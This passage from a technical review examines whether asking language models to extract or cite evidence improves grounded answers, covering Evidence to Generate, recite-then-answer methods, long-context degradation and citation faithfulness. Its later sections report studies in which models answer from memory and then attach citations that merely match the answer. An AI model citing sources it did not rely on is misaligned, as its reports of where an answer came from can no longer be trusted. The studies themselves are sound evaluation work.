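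The abstract emphasizes the result in the last row of the table and gives its margin over chain-of-thought as 18%, but the two scores differ by 15.2 percentage points. The more serious problem is that the scores come from different sets of questions. Parvez took the chain-of-thought score from *Cumulative Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2023), which credits it to Sun, Xu and colleagues (2023). In *DetermLR*, they had reviewed the LogiQA test set and kept only 179 questions. The chain-of-thought score therefore corresponds to 69 correct answers out of 179, while the evidence prompt's corresponds to 350 out of 651. These figures don't show how much of the gap comes from the prompt.

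The PaLM 2 row is probably a fairer guide to the gain on LogiQA. It shows an improvement of two points, or 13 questions, which could easily be due to chance. LogiQA is also a poor test of evidence extraction because its texts average only 77 tokens, so there is little text to search.

PaLM 2's gains on the other tests can be misleading too. Parvez reports a rise from 29.4 to 46.8 on HotpotQA and from 56.3 to 81.3 on FEVER. He cites papers from 2022 for the lower scores, but Google released PaLM 2 in May 2023, so those scores must belong to an older model.

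### An answer that overrides the text

One HotpotQA question asks whether Dafeng District and Dazhou are in the same Chinese province. According to the documents, Dafeng is in Jiangsu and Dazhou is in Sichuan, so the answer is no. With the chain-of-thought prompt, the model placed both in Sichuan and answered yes. It had evidently processed the documents, because its response added that "False information is given in the context" about the two places being in different provinces.

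The model found the relevant information but rejected it in favour of a false claim of its own, which is a different failure from missing a passage in a long document. In the lease example, the equivalent would be reading clause 14, calling it a misprint and answering "30 days". With the evidence prompt, the model stated that Dafeng is in Jiangsu and Dazhou is in Sichuan, and answered no.

The example fits the hypothesis that writing out a passage helps it outweigh knowledge from training, but does not prove the hypothesis, because Parvez picked the example by hand and changed both the wording and the number of calls. The evidence also opens with the conclusion that the two places are not in the same province, so the second call could have repeated that conclusion without comparing the provinces.

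It is harder to say how often such errors happen. Parvez examined 50 HotpotQA questions to find out why chain-of-thought prompting failed, and describes two main problems. In the first, the model reached the right answer in its reasoning but did not give it as its final answer. This happened in 23% of the wrong answers to "who", "what" and similar questions. In 75% of the wrong answers to yes-or-no questions, the reasoning pointed to the opposite of the final answer. The second problem was reasoning with no basis in the text, which accounted for 23% of the errors on "who" and "what" questions and 25% on yes-or-no questions.

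An item elsewhere in the appendix shows the first problem. Asked in which Formula One team Damon Hill replaced Nigel Mansell, the model reasoned that he replaced Mansell "in Williams team" but gave "Nigel Mansell" as its answer. A second call that rereads the reasoning could fix this error without an extraction step. The order of the fields might also have contributed, because a model that writes its answer first cannot correct it when the reasoning turns out differently.

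Reasoning with no basis in the text is more relevant to unsupported claims. Parvez reports that asking for evidence reduced this error to 8%, his only figure for grounding itself. But that figure comes from at most 50 questions, probably including very few yes-or-no questions, since 75% and 25% could be three errors and one. The eight main tests measure only how well final answers match a reference, so unsupported claims in the explanation don't affect the scores.

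In a dialogue that Parvez presents as a success, a user asks a retired programmer how long it took to learn to write software. With the chain-of-thought prompt, the model replied that the question had nothing to do with the supplied text. With the evidence prompt, it found a passage about how long software takes to complete, and replied that learning to create software takes varying amounts of time, depending partly on the learner's ability. This claim is unsupported because the passage concerns how long projects take, not how long people take to learn, though the reply is sensible and many people would prefer it. In a small trial on about 20 dialogues, volunteers preferred the evidence prompt's replies 71% of the time. They judged correctness, naturalness and similarity to a reference reply together, so the figure does not measure grounding alone.

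Parvez gives further reasons why the wording should work, including less speculation and more accountability. He got them by asking ChatGPT and Gemini Pro what the advantages of his instruction were. Their replies are hypotheses at best, since a model's explanation of why a prompt changes its behaviour is unreliable.

### Where asking for evidence made answers worse

In one failure the paper reports, the model was asked who has the most trophies in the Premier League. With the chain-of-thought prompt, it correctly answered Manchester United. With the evidence prompt, it extracted a true sentence about Alan Shearer's record for the most Premier League goals and answered "Alan Shearer". Parvez attributes the error to an overemphasis on grounding, which kept the model from using its prior knowledge of football. But the answer was not grounded either, because the extracted sentence is about goals,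 not trophies. A program that checked only whether the quote existed in the source would have accepted the answer.

Some of the evidence had no source. For one question, the model had to name an Australian city founded in 1838 with a boarding school that was opened by a prime minister and shares its name with a school in London. With the chain-of-thought prompt, it correctly answered Marion, in South Australia. With the evidence prompt, it answered Melbourne, and wrote that Prime Minister Scullin had opened Melbourne Grammar School there in 1930 and that the school was named after Westminster School. Parvez classes this as a hallucination. Requiring verbatim quotes and automatically searching the source for them would probably have exposed it.

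The evidence prompt also made the model decline to answer more often than chain-of-thought did, with replies such as "unknown" or "cannot be determined". Models of 2026 still have this problem. Parvez gives no count, but one case shows how it happens. The model was asked which of two football figures, Keith Bostic or Jerry Glanville, is younger. According to its chain-of-thought reply, the text gave their birth years, which is enough to work out the answer. With the evidence prompt, the model found no direct statement of who was younger and answered "Unknown". A tenant could likewise fail to get a correct answer if the lease gave a moving-out date and a deadline but not the number of days between them.

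In other cases the model extracted enough evidence but answered only part of the question. When asked who appeared in the video for "Don't Worry Be Happy", it wrote out a sentence naming Bobby McFerrin, Robin Williams and Bill Irwin, then answered "Robin Williams". After Parvez restored the original document to the second call, the answer became "Robin Williams and Bill Irwin", which still left out McFerrin. Another instruction, to answer in fewer than five tokens, was probably part of the cause. Better extraction could not have helped, since the evidence already included all three names.

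A related failure occurred when the evidence left out too much detail from the source. One DROP question asks for the combined share of a city's three smallest racial groups. With the chain-of-thought prompt, the model listed 2.62%, 0.69% and 0.14% and added them correctly to get 3.45%. With the evidence prompt, it stated only that the three came to 3.55%. A second call given that evidence in place of the document could not have found the mistake.

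### Selection-Inference and Chain-of-Note

*Selection-Inference* (Creswell, Shanahan and Higgins, 2022) separated choosing evidence from using it before Parvez did. A model picked relevant facts from the context and then, in a separate call, drew one conclusion from those facts alone. The method added this conclusion to the context and repeated both steps. The second call did not include the question, so the model could not ignore the evidence and guess the answer.

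On ten sets of simple logic puzzles, a model with 7 billion parameters answered 58.75% correctly with this method, compared with 41.32% with chain-of-thought prompting. This gap is much wider than the one Parvez reported on HotpotQA, but the puzzles were small and artificial, and the context contained every fact needed to answer them.

In the selection step, Creswell and colleagues first let the model write out the facts freely, and found that it often made them up. They then had the model score the sentences already in the context and took the highest-scoring one, so it could not invent a fact. Evidence to Generate went back to free writing, which brought back the risk seen in the Melbourne answer.

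*Chain-of-Note* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) instead lets the model see the retrieved documents while it answers. The prompt has the model first write a short note on each document, judging whether it is relevant. With this prompt, GPT-4 averaged 65.7% accuracy over three sets of general-knowledge questions, compared with 64.4% for chain-of-thought and 63.1% for answering directly from the documents.

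Most of that small gain came from one dataset, TriviaQA, where the notes raised accuracy from 71.2% with chain-of-thought to 74.6%. But GPT-4 scored 74.2% on the same questions without any documents. The notes may have helped mainly by letting the model ignore unhelpful documents and answer from what it already knew, which the method explicitly allows. That is reasonable for trivia, but for a question about a lease it would produce the kind of unsupported answer that an evidence-extraction prompt is supposed to prevent.

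### Line citations in newer models

All of these experiments used models that are now old. In the closest recent test, *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues, October 2026) compared ordinary answers with answers that cite numbered lines of the context. In the main version of the prompt, the example reply lists the line numbers before the answer, so the model selects its evidence first, but it writes out only the numbers, not the passages. The baseline prompt asks only for an answer, so the gains are not measured against chain-of-thought.

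Citations made no measurable difference on an easy test, in which two related facts sat among thousands of unrelated sentences. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash answered at least 98% of questions correctly at every text length, with or without citations. A harder test used book text and questions that share few words with the relevant sentence. For example, the text mentions that Stuart is vegan, and the question is who cannot eat brandade, a dish made with fish. Citing lines raised the accuracy of the Claude Sonnet and Gemini models on this test by 9 to 19 points in texts of 300,000 to 900,000 characters, but GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model, did not improve. The citation prompt also included an instruction to use only the context and allowed "NA" as an answer, so the citations may not account for the whole gain.

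In the same study, Banerjee and colleagues tested a version of the Dafeng problem. They planted sentences that contradict common knowledge, such as a statement that black coffee contains steamed milk, and asked questions whose expected answers depended on them. Asking for evidence did not ensure that a model would accept what the evidence stated. With the citation prompt, GLM-5.2's accuracy was 79% when the planted sentences were true and 72% when they contradicted common knowledge, while GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy fell from 28% to 8%.

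Banerjee and colleagues ran a cleaner comparison, using news articles and two prompts that differed in only one sentence. Each question required two to four facts from different articles. Asking for line numbers raised GPT-5's accuracy from 82% to 86% and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 68% to 82%, while Gemini 3 Flash's fell from 80% to 78%. There were only 50 questions, so GPT-5 gained two correct answers, Sonnet 4.5 gained seven and Gemini lost one. They also checked the citations, which Parvez had not done. When asked for line numbers, Sonnet 4.5 answered 41 questions correctly, but it cited every line the answer required for only four of them.

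## Reciting the evidence and answering without the document

Evidence to Generate usually drops the document before its final answer, but Parvez's scores don't show whether dropping it helps. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, give a reason it might. They found that long inputs made models less accurate even when the models could copy every word they needed and the rest of the input was blank. As a remedy, they had the model recite the relevant text and then answer from a fresh prompt that held only that text and the question. With long inputs, this raised a small model's score on school mathematics from 35.5% to 66.7%. GPT-4o, which already did well without it, never gained more than four percentage points.

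### Making the evidence easy to find

When a model gives a wrong answer about a long text, it may have missed the relevant passage or failed to use it. Du and colleagues wanted to measure the second kind of failure, so they made the passage as easy to find as they could. They took short problems from existing tests and split each into evidence and a question. They put the evidence in one piece at the very start of the input and the question at the end. Between them they put Paul Graham's essays, which Anthropic also used as filler in its needle test of Claude 2.1.

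Most of the problems came from three well-known tests: MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions), GSM8K (school mathematics) and HumanEval (short programming tasks). Du and colleagues also created a simple test, VarSum, in which the model is given the values of 50 variables and must add three of them. For GSM8K, the evidence included worked reasoning steps as well as the problem, so the model did not have to do all the reasoning itself.

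To check that a model could find the evidence, the researchers told it to recite the evidence and the question word for word, and counted any difference from the original as a failure. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, passed on 970 of 1,000 MMLU problems with 30,000 tokens of filler, the same share as with none. Yet its accuracy on the problems fell from 63.2% without filler to 39.0% with it. Guessing among four options would score 25%, so the model lost nearly two thirds of its advantage over guessing. Mistral-7B, another small open-weight model, recited perfectly 99% of the time on VarSum with 30,000 tokens of filler, but its accuracy fell even further, from 68% without filler to 2%.

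However, the recitation and accuracy figures come from separate runs. A model that can copy a passage on request may still fail to look it up when the prompt asks only for an answer. On MMLU, the answering prompt ended with "The correct option is", so Llama had to choose immediately. The recitation prompt also told the model to answer after reciting, but the paper reports only how well it recited. Its accuracy in that run would have shown whether quoting first is enough with the filler still in the prompt.

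### Blank filler and masked filler

Essays can distract a model, so Du and colleagues next used whitespace as filler. With 30,000 tokens of it, Llama's accuracy on MMLU was still 20.2 points lower than with no filler. In one of their examples, the problem states that x1 = 100, x2 = x1 and x3 = x2 + 46, and asks for x3. After 25,000 whitespace tokens, the model correctly wrote that x2 equals 100. It then wrote that it did not have the value of x2 and could not determine the answer, although its reply contained all the evidence.

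They then moved the evidence to the end, next to the question, with all the whitespace before it. Llama's MMLU score was still 19.4 points lower at 30,000 tokens, though its GSM8K score fell by only 7.1. This casts some doubt on the idea that extraction helps by bringing the passage close to the answer, since the passage here was already as close as it could be.

In the last version they masked the filler, so Llama could draw only on the evidence and the question, though their positions were still 30,000 tokens apart. Its MMLU score fell by 21.1 points. Du and colleagues connect this drop to training, in which models encounter some positions much more often than others.

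None of these versions removes both the long distance between evidence and question and the thousands of extra tokens the model has to process. Masking leaves the distance, and whitespace in front of the evidence leaves the tokens. "Length alone" could therefore mean either, and the cause may differ between the two cases.

Stronger models of the time lost less accuracy. With 30,000 whitespace tokens, GPT-4o lost 1 point on MMLU and 7 on GSM8K, while Gemini 2.0 gained 6.2 on GSM8K. A Claude model fell from 82.2% to 14.6% on MMLU, well below chance, so it had probably stopped answering in the expected format. The reporting on this model is careless. It is called Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the text and Claude 3.5 in the results, and its VarSum and HumanEval scores are identical. Du and colleagues did not run the recitation check on these three models, partly because the models sometimes refused to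 recite. They also ran each experiment only once.

### Length and distraction in newer models

Irrelevant text also lowers the scores of reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) put Shakespeare's plays in front of olympiad mathematics problems. All five models they tested scored lower, with drops ranging from 2.5 points for Gemini 3 Flash Preview to 9.8 for gpt-oss-120b. Their reasoning also became shorter, by about half for gpt-oss-120b. In the few models they examined more closely, most of the missing reasoning was the double-checking that normally follows a first candidate answer.

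Rodionov and colleagues then tested whether removing the plays would help. They took reasoning that two models had written with the plays in the prompt, added "Wait, let's check everything again", and let the models continue with or without the plays. Gemma 4 31B's accuracy rose from 67.0% to 68.3% with the plays and to 71.8% without them. Qwen3.5-27B's rose from 67.8% to 68.5% and 69.3%, respectively. Removing irrelevant text can help a reasoning model too, though the extra gain for Qwen was 0.8 points. Asking for maximum effort at the start did not bring the reasoning back to its normal length.

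Other results suggest that confusing text does more harm than length. When Zhang and colleagues put a school mathematics problem at the end of up to 64,000 tokens of solved examples, all nine of their models still solved at least 86% of the problems. MiMo-v2-Flash failed on most problems placed in the middle of 64,000 tokens of solved examples, but it solved all 50 when the surrounding text was unrelated news and encyclopedia articles. Among the five older models, 76% of the wrong answers to problems in the middle matched the answer to one of the solved examples. School mathematics may be too easy to reveal a smaller effect of length, since Rodionov and colleagues found that the loss occurred mainly on medium and hard problems.

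*Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues, 2026) also varied the filler while keeping the length at about 20,000 tokens. Claude Sonnet 4 answered every question correctly when the other records were unrelated. When they had the same format as the relevant record, 89% of its 36 usable replies were correct. A lease poses a similar problem if it gives different notice periods for the tenant, the landlord and rent increases.

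They explain such errors as competition for attention. Suppose that each irrelevant passage has a probability q of being too weak to draw attention away from the evidence. If the passages are independent, the chance that all N of them are too weak is

q^N,

which shrinks as N grows. Cutting the context to K passages raises this chance to q^K, but risks cutting the evidence as well. The theory offers a good reason to shorten a context full of similar clauses. It cannot explain the drop with masked filler, because masked tokens don't compete for attention at all.

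*LEAPS* (2026) supports the distinction between finding and using information. As inputs grew from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, models' performance fell much more on tracking changing states and learning patterns than on recall. *Context-Length Robustness in Question Answering Models* (2026) added irrelevant text while keeping the evidence and difficulty constant, and reports trends similar to those Du and colleagues found.

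These studies measure accuracy, but a wrong answer is not always unsupported. Roig gives more direct evidence about fabrication. Across 26 models, median accuracy was 10.4 points lower with 128,000 tokens of context than with 32,000, and most models also fabricated more often. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, invented answers to 54% of the questions about missing facts, up from 42%. Longer contexts also contain more competing material, so length itself may not have caused the increase.

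### Reciting the text and starting again

Du and colleagues' remedy turns a long task into a short one. For tests with many documents, the first prompt tells the model to choose the most relevant ones and "copy them fully WORD BY WORD", without making any up. A program then puts the copied documents and the question into a new prompt. In their example, which asks what type of film both *500 Years Later* and *Manson* are, GPT-4o copied the two documents about these films, then answered "Documentary film" when given the new prompt.

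In Evidence to Generate, a draft answer can influence which evidence the model picks. The recitation step avoids this because the model does not answer the question during it. The model also copies whole documents instead of single sentences, so it is less likely to cut off a qualification. For the tenant's question, it would copy all of clause 14.

Du and colleagues tested the remedy on GSM8K, with essays as filler, and on QA1 and QA2, two tasks from the long-context test set RULER. Both RULER tasks hide the relevant documents among irrelevant ones. QA2's questions, which each draw on two documents, come from HotpotQA. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

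| Test and model | Length in tokens | Answering directly | Reciting, then answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Mistral-7B | no filler | 70.6 | 76.2 |
| GSM8K, Mistral-7B | 3,750 | 49.3 | 71.4 |
| GSM8K, Mistral-7B | 26,250 | 35.5 | 66.7 |
| QA1, GPT-4o | 4,000 | 90.4 | 92.2 |
| QA1, GPT-4o | 128,000 | 88.2 | 88.2 |
| QA2, GPT-4o | 4,000 | 71.2 | 73.2 |
| QA2, GPT-4o | 32,000 | 68.4 | 72.4 |
| QA2, GPT-4o | 128,000 | 63.2 | 65.4 |

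Mistral gained 5.6 points even with no filler to cut, so shortening the prompt can't explain the whole effect. Writing the problem out or calling the model a second time may also help. But the gain grew to 31.2 points at 26,250 tokens, so most of it seems to depend on length.

GPT-4o's results are less clear. Its gain on QA1 disappeared at 128,000 tokens, and its gain on QA2 was largest at 32,000, although a remedy that worked only by undoing the harm from length should have helped most with the longest inputs. Finding the right documents probably became harder as there were more to search, which would have cancelled some of the benefit. The gains are also small in absolute terms. All the RULER scores are multiples of 0.2, which fits 500 questions per test, so four points would be 20 answers.

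The paper does not compare the remedy with reciting and then answering in the same long prompt, which is the form Anthropic recommends. Some evidence suggests that the single prompt would do worse. *Copy Less, Ground More* (2026) reports that, on mathematics problems in 64,000-token contexts, models, even Claude Opus 4.5, were less accurate when their reasoning copied more of the context. This is only a correlation, though, and a model may copy more when a problem is hard. Another option is to keep the whole document and repeat selected passages near the question. Zhao, Qiu and colleagues (2026) did this in *ReContext*, and the average accuracy of three small models rose from 24% to 30%.

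### How complete the extraction must be

Whether the remedy pays off depends on how often the model fails to copy a passage it needs. Let r be the chance that the extracted evidence is complete, a the accuracy when it is complete, and b the accuracy of answering directly from the whole document. Assume for now that the answer is always wrong when the evidence is incomplete. The remedy then has an accuracy of r · a, so it beats direct answering when

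r > b / a.

For Mistral at 26,250 tokens, b is 35.5%. The score for reciting with no filler, 76.2%, can serve as an estimate of a, because copying is easiest without filler. The threshold is then 35.5/76.2, or about 0.47, so the remedy would raise the score even if Mistral copied all the evidence only half the time. Its actual score with the remedy, 66.7%, would correspond to an r of about 0.88.

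For GPT-4o on QA1 at 128,000 tokens, b is 88.2%. If we use its recite-then-answer score at 4,000 tokens, 92.2%, as an estimate of a, then r must be above 0.96 for reciting to help. Roughly one failed extraction in 23 would cancel the gain. The estimate is probably too low, since some extractions may have failed at 4,000 tokens too, but even if a were 100%, r would have to be above 0.88.

Since a can't be more than 100%, r must be greater than b. The better a model already answers from the whole document, the fewer extraction errors it can make and still benefit. Weaker models have more to gain but may also be worse at extraction. Du and colleagues left the open-weight models' RULER results out of the paper because failed extraction pushed their scores below those of direct answering. They say the remedy requires perfect retrieval, but by this calculation, at least a model that does badly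 on long inputs can benefit without it.

The assumption that incomplete evidence always leads to a wrong answer is too strict, because a model can guess or use its knowledge from training. If f is its accuracy with incomplete evidence, the condition becomes

r > (b − f) / (a − f).

This lowers the threshold whenever a is greater than b. But these extra correct answers are unsupported, so they should not count as successes for a reader who needs grounded answers.

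Such a reader may also prefer an abstention to a wrong answer. Suppose that each wrong answer cancels out a correct one and that an abstention counts as zero. Suppose also that the model abstains whenever the extracted evidence is incomplete, and never otherwise. The condition is then

r > (2b − 1) / (2a − 1),

provided that a is above 50%. For GPT-4o on QA1 this lowers the threshold from 0.96 to 0.91. The prompt in Du and colleagues' test told the model to give only the answer, without offering a way to abstain. A model also can't abstain over a gap that it doesn't notice, such as the missing exception in clause 22 of the lease.

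Ghaffari and colleagues measured all the quantities needed to check the calculation. They gave GPT-4.1 100 questions of the QA2 type, with contexts of up to 512,000 tokens. Instead of having the model recite evidence, they used ranking software to pick the 16 passages that best matched the words of the question. They deliberately left out a quoting step, so their experiment isolates the effect of shortening the context. For contexts of up to 32,000 tokens, direct accuracy stayed between 65% and 68%, and shortening did not improve accuracy.

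At 512,000 tokens, the software kept all the evidence for 79 of the 100 questions. GPT-4.1 answered 56 of these correctly from the selected passages and 47 from the full context. For the other 21 questions, it answered 3 correctly from the selected passages and 10 from the full context. In total, it answered 59 correctly from the selected passages and 57 from the full context. Under the simple condition, selection helps only if r, the share of questions with all their evidence kept, is above 0.80. The actual r was 0.79, so the condition predicts a tiny loss. Counting the three correct answers from incomplete evidence lowers the threshold to 0.75, which correctly predicts a small gain.

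Picking more passages worked better. With 192 passages, the software kept all the evidence for 93% of the questions, and GPT-4.1's score rose to 64% with a prompt of only about 25,000 tokens. That is seven points higher than with the full context, a borderline difference (95% confidence interval 0 to 14 points). Still, it suggests that a prompt should ask for every passage that might matter, since a few irrelevant passages do less harm than a missing one.

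Complete extraction is much harder when a question needs several facts. For the news questions used by Banerjee and colleagues, a search by similarity of meaning returned ten passages at a time. The passages included at least one needed fact for 82% of the questions, but all the needed facts for only 19%.

Current models differ widely in how completely they pick out evidence. In another of Banerjee and colleagues' tests, the answer depended on two lines in a long text, one about a character and one stating a general fact. GPT-5 cited the line about the character 95% of the time and the general fact 99% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 cited them 65% and 21% of the time, so a fresh prompt containing only the lines it cited would usually lack at least one of them. A model could often supply the missing general fact from training, because it agreed with common knowledge, but could not supply an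 exception that appears only in the tenant's lease.

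## Whether the extracted passage determines the answer

A model can quote the right clause and give the right answer without basing the answer on the clause. Suppose the tenant's model tends to answer "60 days" from its training, not "30 days" as before. If it quotes clause 14 and answers "60 days", it may have taken the figure from the clause, or the figure may have come from training and the model may have picked clause 14 because it matched. The reply is the same either way, so checking the quote against the lease cannot show which happened.

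An experimenter can test whether the extracted passage determines the answer by changing a number in it, such as "60" to "90", and checking whether the answer changes to match. The closest published tests change the source passages, or the model's attention to them, and leave the extracted quote unchanged.

Comparing a quote with the answer is enough to show whether the two match. Testing whether quoting improves answers requires comparing scores with and without the instruction to quote, and testing whether the quote causes the answer requires changing the quote and seeing whether the answer changes. *ProvenAI* (2026) makes similar distinctions for systems that cite retrieved documents, separately scoring whether the answer is right, whether the cited titles match the expected ones, and whether removing a document changes the answer or the citations.

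A quote can also cause an answer and make it worse, as probably happened with the Alan Shearer answer in Parvez's study.

### Where to make the change

The test is simplest when a program splits the work into two calls, because the experimenter can edit the evidence between them. Write e₆₀ for the true clause and e₉₀ for the edited one. The effect of the edit on the second call is

p("90 days" | e₉₀, q) − p("90 days" | e₆₀, q).

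A value near 1 means the answer follows the quote, and a value near 0 means the edit makes almost no difference. Du and colleagues' recite-then-answer method would suit this test well.

In a single reply the lease stays visible and still gives 60 days, so the result is harder to read:

| What the experimenter edits | If the answer is "90 days" | If the answer is "60 days" |
|---|---|---|
| The quote, with the lease removed | It follows the quote | It comes from training |
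| The quote, with the lease still visible | The quote outweighs the lease and training | It comes from the lease or from training |
| The lease, before the model extracts anything | It follows the lease, with or without help from the quote | It comes from training |

The middle row also requires the experimenter to insert edited text into the model's reply, which most current Claude models no longer allow. The last row is the easiest to test on any model, but it shows only that the answer depends on the context. The model could take "90" directly from the lease and copy out the clause without using it to answer.

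### Citations that match an answer the model already has

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, use the term post-rationalization for when a model answers from what it learned in training, then looks for support in the documents in some shallow way, such as matching words. Their example is the question "What is the capital of Germany?" One document states that the capital is Berlin, and another that Berlin has the best nightlife. A model that learned the answer in training might cite the first document, and the citation would be correct but misleading about where the answer came from. It might also cite the second just because it contains the word "Berlin".

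By their definition, a citation is faithful if the model received the cited document, the document supports the statement, and the document had a causal effect on the statement. They derive two tests from this. If someone alters the relevant information in the document, the model should change its statement or arrive at it in another way, for instance from memory. If someone adds irrelevant documents, the citations should stay the same as long as the answer does.

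The first test resembles the change from 60 to 90, but it can miss the clause's influence. A model that normally reads clause 14 might fall back on its training when the clause looks wrong, and so answer "60 days" both times even though the clause caused the first answer.

In the second test, Wallat and colleagues used Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to write answers grounded in supplied documents, and 1,444 real search questions with five Wikipedia passages each. Cohere's prompt has the model list the relevant documents, then those it should cite, then write an answer without citations, and finally write the answer with citations. The model therefore selects its documents before answering but attaches them to particular words afterwards.

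The researchers took short cited phrases, such as "Emperor penguin", from the finished answers, added each one to the end of a different document, and asked the question again. A bare phrase doesn't support any claim, so a model that cites the altered document is probably matching words. In the tenant example, this would be like adding "60 days" to the end of a clause about pets and finding that the model now cites that clause.

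The model repeated its original statement in 63% to 70% of cases, so its new citation for that statement could be checked. When the phrase was in a random document, the model cited that document 12% of the time (116 of 936). The figure was 57% for documents the model had earlier judged relevant but not cited, and 55% for documents it had cited for something else.

Wallat and colleagues summarize this as up to 57% of citations lacking faithfulness, which is more than the test can show. The 57% is the share of planted phrases that received a citation in one of three conditions, not the share of ordinary citations that the model attached to a ready-made answer. A passage about penguins that ends with "Emperor penguin" is also a more plausible source than a random passage with the same ending, so the 12% is better evidence of word matching. The model may also have read the answer in the right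 passage, cited that passage, and then cited the altered one.

The experiment never changed the information that supported an answer, so it can't show how many answers came from memory. It also relies on the assumption that an extra phrase doesn't change how the model finds the answer. Wallat and colleagues acknowledge this assumption and the limits of testing one model on one set of questions. The experiment does show that a citation can match an answer for reasons that have little to do with whether the cited text supports it.

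van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked for the cause inside a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They asked questions about single facts, once with a relevant document, such as "Kampala is the capital of Uganda", and once with an unrelated one. The prompt told the model to cite only what it had taken from the document. They then copied parts of the model's internal state from one run into the other and measured how much this changed its tendency to open a citation bracket after the answer.

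That tendency depended heavily on an early match between "Uganda" in the document and "Uganda" in the question. The model's state at the answer, "Kampala", was not among the most decisive influences, although a citation that reported where the answer came from should depend on it. Van Dort and Heuss conclude that the model can decide to cite in parallel with answering. But their method traces what caused the citation, not the answer, so the answer may still have come from the document. The most detailed analysis also covered only sentences built from a single template, where matching names is an unusually good shortcut.

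### Changing the value in the source

Abbas, Zia and Windridge ran a test much closer to the tenant's in *Cited but Unused* (2026). They took a number, often a year, that appeared in both a model's answer and the retrieved passages, replaced it with a false one throughout the passages, and asked the question again. They counted an answer with the new number as coming from the passages, and one with the original number as coming from memory. They tested Llama-3.1-8B and five sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 model on 800 questions, each with five passages.

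Most answers followed the edited passages. The original number appeared in 1.2% of classifiable cases for the smallest Qwen model, 13.3% for the largest (14 billion parameters), and 15.7% for Llama. Models usually used the new number even when they knew the original. Without any passages, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model could produce the original number for 220 of the claims, but it followed the edited passages for 191 of those. This is good evidence that supplied text can outweigh knowledge from training, at least in small models.

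In the four larger models, between 89% and 100% of the remembered answers carried a citation, about the same share as among answers that followed the passages. After the edit, the cited passages gave a different number from the one in the answer. With the original passages, these citations would probably have looked correct.

Abbas and colleagues also tried to detect remembered answers with software that judges whether one text supports another, but it did no better than chance. They explain that a model answering from memory chooses a citation that agrees with its answer, so a support check can't detect the problem. This does happen in ordinary use, but it can't explain the result here, because no edited passage agreed with the remembered answer. The software was apparently bad at noticing changed numbers. For the 7-billion-parameter model, searching the cited passages for the number in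 the answer would have caught all 35 cases.

The same model kept the original year more often when the change was larger. It did so in 4.6% of cases for changes of 2 to 5 years, 8.2% for changes of 18 to 40 years (the standard setting), and 16.3% for changes of 120 to 200 years. A model may reject an implausible figure in a passage that it would otherwise have relied on, so for the lease, 90 days is a better replacement than 900.

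An edit can also leave the original answer elsewhere in the text. In an earlier version of the experiment, Abbas and colleagues changed the text of the passages but not their titles. A passage called "2016 Summer Olympics" could then give the year as 2029, and a model that answered 2016 might have read it in the title. When they corrected the titles and dropped questions that contained the number, the measured rates fell by roughly half. A lease can have the same problem if the notice period also appears on a summary page.

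In 140 cases, the largest Qwen model gave the number from the passage, added the number it remembered, and objected that the source seemed wrong. The original scoring had no category for these replies, so the published rate of 13.3% counts them as following the passages. Leaving them out would raise the rate to 20%, or 56 of 280 cases. For the tenant, the most useful reply would be of this kind, such as "The lease requires 90 days, although 60 is more common, so it may be worth asking the landlord."

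Deleting a passage is easier than editing it but less informative, because a model that has learned the usual period can answer "60 days" without clause 14, even if it relied on the clause when it was present. Abbas and colleagues tested whether deletion could distinguish remembered claims from other claims, using a score based on removing passages one at a time. In pairs with one claim of each kind, the score ranked the two correctly 54% to 67% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% for guessing.

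A better signal was how much the passages changed the model's prediction at the disputed number, which ranked 79% of such pairs correctly on average. Even so, remembered claims were so rare that at most 45% of the claims it flagged were really from memory. If missing a remembered claim costs c times as much as a false alarm, flagging pays only when the share of correct flags is above

1 / (1 + c).

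When misses and false alarms were weighted equally, the threshold was 50%, and flagging never reduced the total weighted error. When a miss counted three times as much as a false alarm, the threshold fell to 25%, and flagging reduced the total for three of the six models. The signal is limited because it mostly reflects the information a model had beforehand, not the information it used.

The swap shows which source a model follows when the text and the model's training conflict, but not how much each contributes when they agree. They agree in most leases and most answers, and either could then be enough to produce the answer. The method also discarded roughly a fifth of cases because neither number clearly appeared alone, and it applied only to answers with a suitable number. It supports the causal claim that most of these answers depended on the supplied passages. No model extracted a quote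 before answering, so the experiment didn't test whether extraction strengthens that dependence.

### Weakening the evidence inside the model

A model draws information from earlier tokens through a mechanism called attention. At each step, attention adds up a contribution from every earlier token, so a researcher can separate the evidence from everything else. In simplified form, with w for the weight that a token s receives and v for the information it carries,

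attention output = Σ (evidence tokens) wₛvₛ + Σ (other tokens) wₛvₛ.

*A Mechanistic Analysis of In-Context Learning and Out-of-Context Hallucination* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) removed, weakened or amplified the first sum. This leaves the wording of the prompt unchanged, so there is no strange edit that the model might reject. The paper also compared prompts that differed only in the evidence, for instance with 2029 in place of 2024. The models were Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

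When the evidence's contribution was removed, only 10% to 17% of the replies that had correctly stated a fact from the evidence still stated it. In a related test, fully suppressing the evidence changed the model's choice of token at the fact's position in 44% to 88% of cases, while suppressing other parts of the prompt changed it in at most 9%.

Chen and colleagues took real hallucinations from an annotated collection and had the models continue from just before the false fact. With the evidence in place, the models gave the supported fact about 62% of the time. Without the evidence's contribution, they did so 8% to 14% of the time. When the models still went wrong, strongly amplifying that contribution made them choose the supported token 32.5% of the time, compared with 5% for random changes of equal size. Evidence can therefore influence a model but too weakly to determine its answer.

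Chen and colleagues found that, on two-step questions, the final choice depended mainly on the passage containing the final fact. Suppose clause 3 puts the tenant's flat in Category B, and a schedule at the back of the lease sets 60 days' notice for Category B. Clause 3 is what they call the bridge passage, and the schedule contains the final fact. They took questions of this form from MuSiQue, a test set of multi-step questions, and measured the odds of the right answer against the strongest alternative.

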